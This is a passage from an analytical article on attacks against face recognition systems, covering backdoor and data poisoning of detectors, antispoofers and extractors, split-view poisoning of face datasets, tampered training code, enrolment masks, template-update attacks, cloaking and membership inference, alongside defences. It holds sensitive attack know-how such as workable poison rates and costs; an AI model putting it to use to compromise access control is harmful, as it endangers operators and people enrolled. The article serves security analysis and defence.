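| 0.001 | 96.1–99.3% | 5,800 | 1.0 |
| 0.0005 | 99.5–100% | 2,900 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.4–4.2% | 580 | 0.1 |

The attack works almost perfectly with one poisoned photo in 2,000 and fails completely with one in 10,000, so the minimum for this extractor and this patch lies somewhere between those rates. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the network forgets the trigger if too many batches pass without it. They put the minimum at about one poisoned photo per batch, but in their own tests an average of one every two batches was enough. If the photos arrive in random order, about 40% of batches contain the trigger at the higher rate and about 10% at the lower rate.

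The experiment doesn't establish 0.0001 as a safe level. If forgetting is the cause, the limit depends on the batch size. At the same poison rate, a company that trains in batches of 4,096 would have an average of 0.4 poisoned photos per batch, which is close to the number that worked. The experiment also covers only one extractor and one trigger, and fainter or better-designed triggers may behave differently.

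The 2,900 photos are a small fraction of the 5.8 million, but they all carry the same name, in a collection that averages 68 photos per person. Anyone who ranked the names by number of photos would find that one at the top. An attacker also might not be able to add the photos in the first place. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls attacks of this kind "far from feasible" because attackers often know nothing about the system, let alone control its training data.

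### Does the backdoor survive the whole system?

A trigger that works perfectly on an extractor may never get past the detector and the antispoofer. Le Roux and colleagues therefore built 20 complete systems from two detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors, and tested 15 attack scenarios on them. In each scenario, only one part of the system is compromised, usually a backdoored network. Every system-level result assumes an all-to-one attack and an insider who is already enrolled.

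Their measure, the survival rate, is the product of three shares: the triggered faces that the detector finds, the triggered faces that the antispoofer accepts, and the pairs of different people wearing the trigger that the extractor matches. One of the highest results came from a poisoned detector:

$$0.974 \times 0.976 \times 0.983 = 0.934$$

In the landmark shift attack, the attacker adds stripes to training faces and rotates the landmarks in their annotations by 30 degrees. The trained detector then misplaces the eyes and mouth whenever the stripes are present, so the alignment step produces a crooked face. The antispoofer and the extractor, which process the face after alignment, were not poisoned, but neither was trained on such faces. The extractor gives crooked, striped faces of different people embeddings so similar that it matches almost all of them. The attack succeeded in 93.4%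 of attempts.

In the other detector attack, face generation, the attacker trains the detector to report a face where there is only a trigger. The later networks then receive a close-up of the trigger instead of a person. If two people carry the same printed pattern, the extractor receives nearly the same image for both, so they are likely to match.

### What the 96% in the published table means

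The published table for the system in this example lists a "false rejection rate" of 96.0% for AENet, the clean antispoofing network. Taken literally, that figure means AENet would reject 96 of every 100 live people. No operator would install such a system, and a successful attack on it would show very little.

The label is almost certainly wrong. In their July 2025 preprint, Le Roux and colleagues call the same column a false acceptance rate, define it as the share of faces classified as live, and test clean systems on photos of live people. The preprint's average over the 20 systems is 89.8%, which matches the average of the clean rows in the published tables. AENet therefore correctly accepted 96% of live people.

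The extractor column seems to have the same fault, with more serious consequences. It lists a false rejection rate of 3.7% for the clean MobileFaceNet, which would be a false match rate under the preprint's labels. The averages over the 20 systems again agree, at 5.0%. If the 3.7% is a false match rate, the clean extractor wrongly matched 3.7% of pairs of different people, 370 times the rate of 1 in 10,000 that NIST gives as an example for a phone. The figure for RobFaceNet is about 14%. The thresholds in these tests were very lenient, and a door with a stricter threshold would stop some of the attacks.

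A stricter match threshold would probably do little against a patch backdoor in the extractor and rather more against matches that depend on chance resemblance. The evidence comes from comparing RobFaceNet with IR-SE-50, whose clean false match rate was only about 0.7%. When Le Roux and colleagues poisoned the antispoofer with glasses as the trigger, RobFaceNet matched 80% of pairs of different people wearing them, but IR-SE-50 matched only 24%. The extractors were clean in this test, so those matches came from people looking alike in the same glasses. When the researchers poisoned the extractor itself with a patch as the trigger, RobFaceNet matched 98% and IR-SE-50 still matched 96%. The two networks also differ in design, so this comparison is only a hint about the effect of the threshold.

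### Results across the 20 systems

With those thresholds in mind, the spread of the results is more informative than the single figure of 93.4%:

| Poisoned network | Attack | Trigger | Survival rate over the 20 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Landmark shift | Stripes | 0.7–93.9% |
| Detector | Landmark shift | Opaque patch | 0.2–32.2% |
| Detector | Face generation | Stripes | 68.3–84.1% |
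| Detector | Face generation | Half-transparent patch | 7.9–62.8% |
| Antispoofer | Fake face accepted as live | Stripes | 18.5–91.5% |
| Antispoofer | Fake face accepted as live | Glasses | 15.0–68.0% |
| Extractor | All-to-one, poison-label | Stripes | 34.8–78.3% |
| Extractor | All-to-one, poison-label | Patch | 17.7–20.8% |

The range in the first row comes almost entirely from the choice of antispoofer. With AENet, the striped landmark shift survived in at least 81.7% of attempts. With MobileNetV2, it survived in at most 1.6%, because that antispoofer rejected nearly all the crooked faces. An operator could hardly have known this in advance, and MobileNetV2 let through slightly more extractor patches than AENet did.

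The extractor is a poor target for an attacker with a wearable trigger. The backdoor works in at least 94% of cases once the face reaches the extractor, but a clean antispoofer stops about four in five faces with a patch on them. Le Roux and colleagues succeeded in 21.9% to 26.3% of cases against entirely clean networks by having the insider enrol in an adversarial mask, the attack that *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* proposes. Poisoning the extractor with a patch did no better than that.

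These survival rates cover only the later visitor's attempt. The insider also has to enrol with the trigger, and faces the same odds if enrolment uses the same antispoofer. At a 20% survival rate, enrolment may take several tries. That is easy on an unsupervised phone, but a human resources officer would probably notice the repeated attempts.

When Le Roux and colleagues placed a face quality check before the antispoofer, the survival rate of the extractor patch rose from 19.8% to 51.3%. An added filter can only remove faces, so the two tests must have differed in some other way as well. The quality check itself blocked few of the patched faces, since it passed 90% of them.

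After a master-face attack with a patch, the poisoned extractor GhostFaceNetV2 performed normally when tested alone. Inside the complete system, however, it unexpectedly matched more than 98% of all pairs, with or without the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that grey padding added by the alignment step resembled the trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor every time. A company that tested only the extractor would have missed this fault and deployed a system that accepted almost everyone.

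### A sticky note in front of the camera

Most of these experiments use digital triggers that are identical in every photo. *Trembling triggers*, a study of backdoors in face recognition, points out that a backdoor's practical danger depends on how the model responds to an approximate trigger. For example, a sticker on a real face may appear at an angle, in shadow or half covered by a finger.

Le Roux and colleagues tested this with a beige sticky note. They photographed the note 20 times, held in a hand at different angles, and used the cropped pictures to poison a MobileFaceNet. The attack had a 100% success rate on digital images. They then built a complete system with a webcam and collected pictures of ten people nine times over two days, which gave more than 50 pairs of different people per day.

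The attack worked in about 70% of pairs when both pictures came from the same day, but in only about 20% when they came from different days. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. The lower figure is the relevant one for a door, since an insider would normally enrol days or months before anyone used the record. The attack also failed when a hand hid two or more sides of the note, or when somebody had drawn on it. Both percentages are rough because the test used only ten people and one kind of note. A patient attacker could also look for a better trigger.

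Face generation worked better, succeeding in more than 95% of attempts when the same pattern, printed on white paper, was used at enrolment and at the later attempt. The landmark shift had the best digital score but was among the least reliable attacks in front of a camera, because the detector switched between correct and shifted landmarks from one moment to the next.

### Backdoors in the antispoofer

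A backdoor in the antispoofer can remove the need for an insider. An attacker could hold up a photo of Anna that carries the trigger. The antispoofer would accept it as live, and the extractor, working normally, would match it to Anna's template. Le Roux and colleagues didn't measure this attack on a complete system, since all their survival rates assume an enrolled insider.

Researchers showed that someone who can change labels can easily plant the backdoor. They poisoned 10% of the training images by adding triggers to fake faces and relabelling them as live. In isolation, all four triggers worked 100% of the time, but results varied widely inside a complete system. With AENet, the glasses trigger raised the share of fake faces accepted as live from 21% to 87%. A finely optimised pattern called TrojanNN did not raise it, probably because the alignment step destroyed the pattern's details.

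Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, tested the harder case, in which the poisoned photos keep their correct labels. Their trigger is a particular fake, a picture of one person's face on a screen. They used a neural network to hide that fake's features in photos of live people, with hardly any visible change. A spoof detector trained on the altered photos learns to associate those features with live faces, and later accepts the fake.

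On SiW, a dataset of videos of 165 people, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against two antispoofers, at poison rates of 50% and 60%. The attack on the first raised the average error rate from 12.7% to 19.1%, which an attentive developer would notice. Those figures come from a table by Iwamatsu and colleagues, although they say the attack left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The attack on the second was better hidden, because the error rate fell slightly, from 2.6% to 2.0%. On OULU-NPU, which covers 55 people, the highest success rate was 43%, at a poison rate of 80%.

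Iwamatsu and colleagues call their attack a realistic threat, but whether it is depends on who supplies the photos. Its poison rate of 50% is a thousand times the rate that was enough for a poison-label backdoor in an extractor. An attacker who can replace half of a training set must practically be its supplier. That would be far-fetched for an extractor trained on millions of photos from many sources, but antispoofing datasets can include as few as 55 people, and a single supplier could easily provide all of one.

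## Does training in-house on controlled data keep poison out?

Anna's employer can avoid a dishonest supplier by choosing the photos itself and training the model on its own server. That keeps out the supplier's stickers, but the photos, starting weights and training code may still come from outside, and the gallery gains new faces after training ends.

An extractor has to learn from far more people than one employer has, so the company can't simply photograph its own staff. The ArcFace training set covers about 85,000 people. The other networks need data too, and Le Roux and colleagues used other researchers' collections, training their detectors on WIDER-Face and their antispoofers on CelebA-Spoof. "Controlled data" therefore usually means data that somebody else gathered and the operator then checked.

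Labels can also come from outside. For their tests of complete systems, Le Roux and colleagues used an existing network, MTCNN, to mark the faces and landmarks in the photos. An operator who labels training photos this way relies on whoever trained the labelling network.

### Buying part of an old dataset

Many web datasets list the web address and label of each picture but don't include the pictures, because storing and sharing them would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Users download the pictures from the original websites, by which time the list may be years old.

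Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can exploit this delay. When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can register it and serve different pictures from the same addresses. They call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who download from it later get different pictures.

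Three of the datasets they examined consist of faces labelled with names:

| Dataset | Released | Photos | On expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% (4,400 photos) | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% (610 photos) | at least 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% (190 photos) | at least 15 |

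The photo counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages. In their text, Carlini and colleagues give a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for all the datasets they studied, but no dataset in their table exceeds 0.61%, so the table is safer to rely on. They measured downloads by buying six expired domains per dataset and logging the requests from August 2022. They served no pictures, and counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled.

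For $1,000, an attacker can buy more than 0.05% of the photos in each of the three datasets, and 0.05% was the lowest rate at which a patch backdoor worked in the tests by Le Roux and colleagues. The attacker can't change the names on the list, but can make a label wrong by serving a stranger's face with the trigger on it from an address listed under an actor's name. However, the purchased photos probably belong to many different people, while the standard attack puts every poisoned photo under one name.

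That may be less of an obstacle than it seems. For their master-face attack, Le Roux and colleagues trained networks on data that included triggered photos with shuffled names. That attack failed, but an all-to-one attack on the same networks succeeded in 95.5% to 100% of cases. Presumably the networks can't learn any name from such photos and give them all much the same embedding. These tests used a poison rate of 5%, about 30 times what $1,000 buys in VGG Face, so they don't show that a $1,000 attack would work.

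Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack. They searched two datasets of captioned pictures for domains that had changed both owner and content. The only suspicious domain in the first dataset belonged to a speculator who served advertisements, and the second had none. They didn't report such a search for the face datasets.

### Hashes and their cost

Cryptographic hashes stop split-view poisoning if the people who compile the list publish one for each picture and the downloader discards any picture that no longer matches its hash. Security agencies recommend this kind of checksum for training data.

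FaceScrub and PubFig have such hashes, but most people who download the datasets don't benefit from them. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one in each six that could check the hashes. The one for PubFig checks them only if the user runs a second script. VGG Face has no hashes.

Checking hashes also throws away good pictures, because websites resize and recompress them. A captioned dataset from 2018 contained 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving pictures, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that still matches.

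An operator can avoid expired domains by obtaining a complete copy of a dataset instead of a list of image links. Le Roux and colleagues, for example, got their extractor's training set, MS1MV2, from the face.EvoLVe software library. But the operator then has to trust whoever made and stored the copy.

### Weights from somebody else's network

A company with too few photos can download a trained extractor and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on its own data. If the downloaded network has a backdoor, fine-tuning on clean photos can remove it only as a side effect. Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce the loss on those photos, and because none of them contains the trigger, the loss doesn't depend on how the network responds to it.

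Extractors seem to forget a trigger that rarely appears in training, so long and aggressive fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor. But in *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor in a network for American traffic signs could survive retraining for another task, with the trigger still reducing accuracy by 25% on average. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether fine-tuning has removed the backdoor, because the network performs normally when the trigger is absent.

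Fine-tuning can also add a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues created their poisoned extractors by fine-tuning clean ones for 70 passes through the poisoned data. A company that fine-tunes therefore needs both a trustworthy starting network and clean photos. Training from scratch removes the risk from borrowed weights, but the company then needs millions of photos again.

### Code that marks the training data

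*A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) considers a case where a company has clean data and a sealed training environment but uses training code from outside. The attacker who wrote the code never gets into the environment and can only query the finished model to find out which pictures the company trained on.

The altered code generates a synthetic picture for each training picture and makes the model memorise the synthetic one. Later, the attacker queries the model with the synthetic picture that corresponds to a given photo. If the model's output shows that it has memorised the synthetic picture, the photo was in the training data. The weights carry this information out of the sealed environment, so blocking the server's network connection during training doesn't stop the leak.

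On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the attacker identified 100% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. At the same error rate, a standard privacy audit identified 12% to 13% of the training pictures for both the clean and the tampered model. The two models also classified pictures about equally well (88.1% and 88.5% correct), so a company that ran the audit and tested accuracy would have found nothing wrong. Across five datasets and 13 network designs, the attack identified more than 99% of training pictures on average.

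Chen and Pattabiraman tested classifiers that output a probability for each label, so their figures don't carry over directly to an extractor. The attacker also has to submit synthetic pictures and see detailed outputs. A door that only opens or stays shut allows neither, so keeping queries private is a real protection here even if the code is malicious.

In-house training and controlled data don't protect against borrowed code that plants a backdoor, after which the attacker needs only a visitor with the trigger. The first all-to-one attack on extractors, which Le Roux and colleagues later simplified, combined poisoned photos with changes to the training loss. In a survey that Chen and Pattabiraman cite, more than 64% of participants on average admitted to using outside code without reading it. A face recognition team could at least write its own loss function, since the standard angular-margin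 losses are short formulas.

### Enrolling in a mask

Even if the company trains a perfectly clean extractor, the FIBA attack described in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* still works, because it poisons the gallery. As with a backdoor, an insider enrols with a trigger that others can then wear, which in FIBA is a specially designed mask that covers part of the face.

The attack works because extractors rely on a small part of the available facial detail to tell people apart. The mask covers this detail with a strong pattern, so the embeddings of different wearers end up close together. The attacker designs the mask using other extractors and doesn't need the company's weights or photos of the people who will wear it. In tests on six extractors, five commercial services and three devices, the highest success rate was 100%, but this maximum is a poor guide to the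 typical rate.

For one of the clean systems on which Le Roux and colleagues tried the mask, the figures show where the resistance came from:

$$0.976 \times 0.249 \times 0.971 = 0.236$$

The detector found 97.6% of the masked faces, and the extractor matched 97.1% of the pairs that reached it. The antispoofer accepted only 24.9% of the masked faces, which is almost entirely why the overall rate was as low as 23.6%. Its performance may not carry over to other products, since the *Rethinking* experiments also fooled devices with liveness checks, again at rates of up to 100%.

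A much simpler defence is for someone from human resources to watch the employee enrol and ask them to take the mask off. The attack is therefore mainly a danger where people enrol or update their photos unsupervised. The *Rethinking* paper gives the example of a student who enrols in disguise at a university and then sells copies of the trigger.

### Ten steps from Anna to Ben

Faces change with age, beards and glasses, so some systems update a user's template automatically, adding her latest photo each time they let her in. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic showed in *Biometric Backdoors* how an attacker can use these updates to add his own face to her template.

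Suppose all embeddings lie in one plane, with Anna's ten stored photos at 0 degrees and Ben's face at 100 degrees. With a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts anything within 60 degrees, so it rejects Ben. He puts on coloured glasses designed to move his embedding to 59 degrees. The system accepts him as Anna and stores the photo.

If the system compares a new face with the closest stored photo, it will already accept Ben without glasses, because his bare face is only 41 degrees from the photo he has just added. If it uses the average of all stored photos, that average has moved by less than five degrees, so Ben has to return with new glasses. Even if each new photo falls just inside the limit, he needs 11 visits before the system accepts him without glasses. Anna can still get in throughout, so she has no reason to complain.

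Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim with three networks. They counted it as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's ordinary photos:

| How the system compares faces | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the stored photos | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the closest stored photo | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
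| With a learned boundary around the stored photos | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

These results assume a white-box attacker, who has the network and one photo of the victim but not the stored template. When the attacker designed the glasses on a different network, success after ten attempts fell to around 15% (5% to 30%, depending on the networks and the comparison method). Most of these failures happened because the target system never accepted the first pair of glasses.

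Even the 15% is probably too high for a stranger at a door. Lovisotto and colleagues added the glasses to photos digitally and had no antispoofer to get past. In the tests across networks, the attacker still used the target system to estimate how strong the glasses had to be. The thresholds were also lenient, with a FAR between 0.9% and 3%, or 90 to 300 times NIST's example for a phone. A stricter threshold makes each of Ben's steps shorter.

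Lovisotto and colleagues also proposed a detector for these attacks. An attacker's photos all pull the template towards the attacker's face, while genuine changes vary more in direction. The detector measures the angle between the directions of successive updates and raises an alarm if they are too similar. It caught more than 99% of attacks by the second added photo. It also wrongly flagged about 5% to 8% of genuine updates, and 11% to 15% of those in which the user wore glasses, because glasses also shift the template in a consistent direction.

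The detector needs two updates to compare. In a system that uses the closest stored photo, about half of the attacks succeed after one update, so Ben could be inside before the detector can flag the attack. Asking for a PIN before each update, as Windows Hello did when Lovisotto and colleagues wrote their paper, is less convenient but doesn't depend on recognising an attack. An operator can also switch off automatic updates and photograph employees again every few years.

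### When the people in the photos are the poisoners

Some people poison photos to protect themselves. *Fawkes* (2020) introduced a tool that lets people make small changes, called cloaks, to their photos before posting them online. If a company later scrapes the photos and uses them as references, it stores misleading embeddings, and an ordinary photo of the person from a street camera should fail to match. *Fawkes* reported 100% success against face recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

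*LowKey* (2021), which presents a competing tool, criticised that evidence on the grounds that the Fawkes tests on commercial services used a gallery of only 50 images, and that Fawkes assumes operators train their models on each person's photos. Most operators use a fixed extractor and only add a template for each person. The paper also found that the changes Fawkes makes are often visible.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested both tools on photos of 530 celebrities. Their main argument is that a user has to choose the cloak before posting a photo and can't change it once somebody has copied the photo, while the company can choose its extractor years later. Since a face changes slowly, a photo of someone aged 20 can still identify them at 30, so the company can keep the old photos and wait for an extractor that the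 cloak doesn't fool.

Fawkes came out in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, an extractor published only eight months later. LowKey came out in January 2021 and failed against an extractor based on CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released the same month. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had to adapt CLIP to faces themselves and knew of no face recognition product that used it, so LowKey might have worked for longer in practice.

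A company that doesn't want to wait can also use the cloaking tool against the people who use it. It cloaks a set of public photos and trains an extractor to give each photo the same embedding with or without the cloak. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that such an extractor recognised cloaked users with high accuracy. They also trained a detector that identified cloaked photos almost perfectly. They concede that a cloak with a secret random element for each user might resist this training, but nobody had designed one, and it would still be vulnerable to a company that waits.

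*Ulixes* (2020), a paper on another cloak, gives the result as a reason to look for protection that doesn't rely on poisoning. The timing problem applies to any cloak that can't be changed after the photo is uploaded, however well it works against current models. A cloak may still defeat an operator who never upgrades, but the user has no way of knowing who has copied the photo.

Cloaks matter to an in-house system only if its operator takes photos from the web. Anna's employer photographs her at enrolment, so her cloaked profile picture never enters the employer's gallery.

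### Removing poison during training

An operator who has to use outside photos can try to limit the damage. Le Roux and colleagues recommend large datasets with many identities and a cap on photos per identity. In a collection of 5.8 million photos, a cap of 580 per person keeps each identity at or below 0.01% of the total, the rate at which their backdoor failed. The average is 68 photos per person, so this cap would probably exclude few photos.

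But a limit per name does little against an attacker who spreads the trigger over many names.

Le Roux and colleagues also designed a defence called Early Identity Pruning, which works because a simple trigger is easier to learn than a face. If thousands of photos under one name share the same patch, the network learns that name unusually fast. The defence records how often the network assigns each name's photos correctly, and every 500 batches it removes the name with the best score, until it has removed ten. In a collection of 5.8 million photos, it would finish within the first pass through the data.

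It stopped the backdoor in all five extractor designs, and the attack's success rate was zero by batch 3,000. At least nine innocent identities out of thousands were lost, but accuracy remained about the same as in normal training.

In the published pseudocode, a comment describes removing the "best-predicted identity", but the formula below it mistakenly uses arg min, which selects the identity with the lowest accuracy. Anyone who copied the formula would delete the ten people the network identifies least accurately and keep the poison. The formula should use arg max, to match the explanation in the text.

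The corrected version still has limits. It works when training starts from scratch, so it doesn't clean a network that already has a backdoor. It also relies on one name standing out, which is unlikely if the attacker spreads the trigger over many names. An attacker who knows about the defence might choose a trigger that takes longer to learn.

### Catching the trigger at the door

*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification* (2024) describes a defence that works after training and doesn't need access to the weights. The operator runs two feature extractors on every face and translates one extractor's embeddings into the other's space so that they can be compared. For an ordinary face, the two embeddings should roughly match. If a trigger makes one extractor output somebody else's embedding, the two differ, and the system can refuse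 entry. According to the paper, the method should work better against stronger backdoors, because these move the embedding further.

Model pairing suits an operator with a downloaded extractor it doesn't fully trust. But Le Roux and colleagues point out that at least one of the networks has to be clean, and that running several takes more computing power. They expect pairing to work against all-to-one attacks but didn't test it. Two extractors trained on the same poisoned photos might well produce matching results, in which case pairing would miss the attack. The FIBA mask would probably evade pairing too, since it fools clean extractors of different designs in the same way.

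In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) instead look for the trigger in the picture itself. They use five vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, to check each photo for a suspicious object or pattern, and then take a majority vote. If each model missed one trigger in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, the vote would miss fewer than one in 100, but similar models may well miss the same triggers.

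If the vote goes against a photo, the system adds calculated noise to cancel the trigger's effect. It can do this to training photos and to faces presented for recognition. Wahida and colleagues report that the method found and corrected 100% of poisoned images on three datasets without reducing accuracy on clean ones. A perfect score mostly shows that the tests were too easy to reveal the method's limits. Glasses, hats and makeup can all serve as triggers, and many legitimate users wear them.

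The correction step is also poorly suited to a system that controls a door. Wahida and colleagues define it as a small change after which the classifier gives the right name, but a stranger has no right name in the system. It would be safer to refuse entry when a face is flagged and call a guard. Screening a training set of 5.8 million photos with five models would take 29 million judgments, and if the company used an outside service for them, it would have to send that service its face photos.

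### Which channels data control closes

Control over the training data closes the channels that run through that data, provided it covers the detector and the antispoofer as well as the extractor. The other channels need measures of their own:

| Channel | Does control of the training data close it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Web photos that somebody swaps after collection | Yes, if the operator checks hashes from before the swap | A complete copy from a trusted source |
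| Photos with poison in them from the start | Only if the operator can vouch for where they came from | Limits per name and Early Identity Pruning, in part |
| Downloaded weights | No | Training from scratch, or model pairing |
| Borrowed training code | No | Reading or rewriting the code |
| Enrolment in a mask | No | A person who supervises enrolment |
| Automatic template updates | No | A PIN before each update, or no updates |
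| Cloaked photos | Yes, if the operator takes its own gallery photos | A newer extractor |

The strongest form of data control is knowing the source of every photo, but it is also the hardest to achieve for an extractor that needs millions of them. The two gallery attacks are much easier to prevent. Anna's employer could do it this week, without retraining anything, by having someone watch each enrolment and turning off automatic updates.

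## Can an outsider find out whose faces trained the model?

Poisoned photos are meant to give a model hidden behaviour, but ordinary training photos also leave traces in it. Suppose Elena posted photos of herself online years ago, and some ended up in the training set of Anna's employer, a company she has never heard of. An attacker with access to the finished extractor may be able to discover this through membership inference.

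The harm from a positive result depends on the training set. If it was a web collection of 200,000 people, this reveals only that a stranger used Elena's photos, but if a clinic trained the extractor on its patients, the result reveals that she was a patient there.

### One photo or one person

An attacker can ask whether a particular photo was in the training data, or whether any photo of Elena was. DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues (2024), in *Is My Data in Your AI?*, prefer to test single photos. Elena may have agreed to the use of some photos and not others, and showing that the developer used one photo of her also shows that the developer used her face.

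Li, Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *User-Level Membership Inference Attack Against Metric Embedding Learning*, test whether a model was trained on any photos of a person, rather than on a specific photo, because an investigator rarely has the exact training photos. They give the example of a surveillance camera whose owner keeps retraining the model on the people it films. An outsider doesn't have those pictures but can take new ones of the same people.

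### Why the classic attack fails on an extractor

The standard attack dates from 2017, when Shokri and colleagues used it on classifiers. A classifier tends to give higher probabilities to pictures it was trained on than to new ones. The attacker trains "shadow models" to imitate the target, using data the attacker controls, and learns from them how the probabilities differ between pictures inside and outside a training set.

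A deployed extractor doesn't output such probabilities, so *FaceMAE* (2022) concludes that the standard procedure doesn't suit face recognition. In *FaceLeaks* (2020), Liew and Takahashi tried the nearest equivalent, training a classifier to spot members from a single embedding. They used 50 photos each of 200 people from the training data and 200 people from the same collection's test data, and gave the classifier the correct labels for four-fifths of the photos. It still reached an AUC of only 0.52.

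The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack has 1.

An attacker can learn more from several photos of a person than from one, because training tightens only the clusters of people in the training set. Li and colleagues found that the cluster stays fairly tight even for new photos of those people, so the attacker can test Elena without the pictures the company used.

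The simplest measure of tightness is the mean pairwise cosine. For *k* photos of a person with embeddings **e**<sub>1</sub> to **e**<sub>k</sub>, it is the average similarity over all pairs:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)$$

In a made-up example, Ben has three photos of Elena, whose face was in the training set, and three of Farid, whose face was not. The three pairs of Elena's photos have similarities of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.71, a mean of 0.75. Farid's have similarities of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.39, a mean of 0.52. If Ben sets his cut-off at 0.65, he correctly labels Elena a member and Farid a non-member.

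This can be much easier with the training pictures. Li and colleagues tested this on person re-identification, where a system recognises people's whole bodies across several cameras. With new pictures only, their attack was right 67% of the time on one dataset and 74% on another. With the training pictures, accuracy rose to 92% on the first but only 78% on the second. People with many training pictures were also easier to find. On the first dataset, the attack found 69% of those with at least 22 pictures and 45% of those with eight to ten.

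### How much 180 models gave away

Öztürk and Marcel measured how much the clusters reveal and what affects it. They trained 180 models, one for every combination of three network sizes, three angular-margin losses, five numbers of people in the training data and four training lengths. All the training photos came from WebFace4M, a web collection of about 4 million pictures of 206,000 people.

They calculated four statistics for each person, including the mean pairwise cosine and the concentration. The concentration is calculated from the length of the person's average embedding, which is close to 1 if the embeddings all point the same way and smaller if they scatter. If everyone has the same number of photos, the concentration ranks people in exactly the same order as the mean pairwise cosine, so it adds less than it seems to.

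The other two statistics imitate the training loss, so the attacker also needs its scale and margin, which developers sometimes publish. The penalised logit compares each photo with the average of the person's other photos, after adding the margin. The prototype cross-entropy rebuilds the whole loss, using each person's average embedding in place of the discarded layer's vector, so it also accounts for how close the photo is to other people's averages.

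Öztürk and Marcel compared members with non-members from nine benchmarks. Eight of these are other face datasets. The ninth consists of people from WebFace4M whom they had left out of training, so it gives the fairest comparison. The results on it after 40 passes through the training data were:

| People in the training set | AUC of the best single statistic | AUC of all four combined by a small network |
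|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

A likely reason for the decline is that a network trained to distinguish only a few people can learn each of them individually. With 100,000 people, it has to learn features that work for faces in general, and those features also give similar representations to different photos of someone who wasn't in the training data.

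Öztürk and Marcel conclude that the number of people matters far more than the size of the network or the choice of loss. This holds across the whole experiment, but network size does make a difference at 100,000 people. There, the best single statistic reached 0.64 to 0.65 on the smallest network and 0.71 to 0.73 on the largest, and operators prefer large networks.

The figures may overstate what a stranger could do. Öztürk and Marcel don't describe splitting each member's photos into ones used for training and ones left out, so the members' photos were apparently the training photos themselves, and Ben would probably have others. However, the four statistics capture only the shape of the clusters, and Öztürk and Marcel point out that an attack on the raw embeddings could extract more.

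### Why strangers from another dataset make leakage look worse

If one of Farid's three photos shows him in profile, its embedding lies further from the other two, and his mean similarity falls for a reason unrelated to training. If an experiment takes its members from a set of frontal portraits and its non-members from a set full of profiles, an attack can score well just by telling the two sets apart.

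Öztürk and Marcel measured this effect with two benchmarks of the same 500 people, one with only frontal photos and one that adds profiles. For models trained on 100,000 people, they estimate that the profiles alone would raise the AUC by 0.26 and poor image quality by 0.22. Training itself accounted for only 0.21 above chance, and that figure assumes an AUC of 0.71, slightly more than the average of 0.68 for the best single statistics in their table. An auditor who compared Elena with people from a harder dataset could therefore accuse an innocent developer.

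### What a small in-house training set risks

A company that trains only on faces it collected itself controls its data well, but it may have faces from only a few thousand people. In these experiments, an outsider could tell almost perfectly who was in the training set of a model that size.

They were also bad at recognising faces. After training on 1,000 people, the smallest network with the ArcFace loss had an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where FAR and FRR are the same) of 34.6% on a test set balanced across four ethnic groups, which is too high for door access control. After training on 100,000 people, the rate was 3.9%.

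A company with few photos is more likely to fine-tune somebody else's extractor than to train its own. Öztürk and Marcel trained all their models from scratch, so their results don't show how much fine-tuning reveals. But fine-tuning on 1,000 people with an angular-margin loss tightens each person's cluster, as training from scratch does, so the company should assume that it leaves a strong trace until a test shows otherwise.

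### With the weights in hand

An attacker or auditor who has the weights can also examine the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to an embedding. DeAlcala and colleagues do this in their Membership Inference Test (MINT). They feed the extractor photos that they know were or were not in its training data, and train a second network to tell the two groups apart by their activations. The second network was correct up to 90% of the time in tests on three face recognition models.

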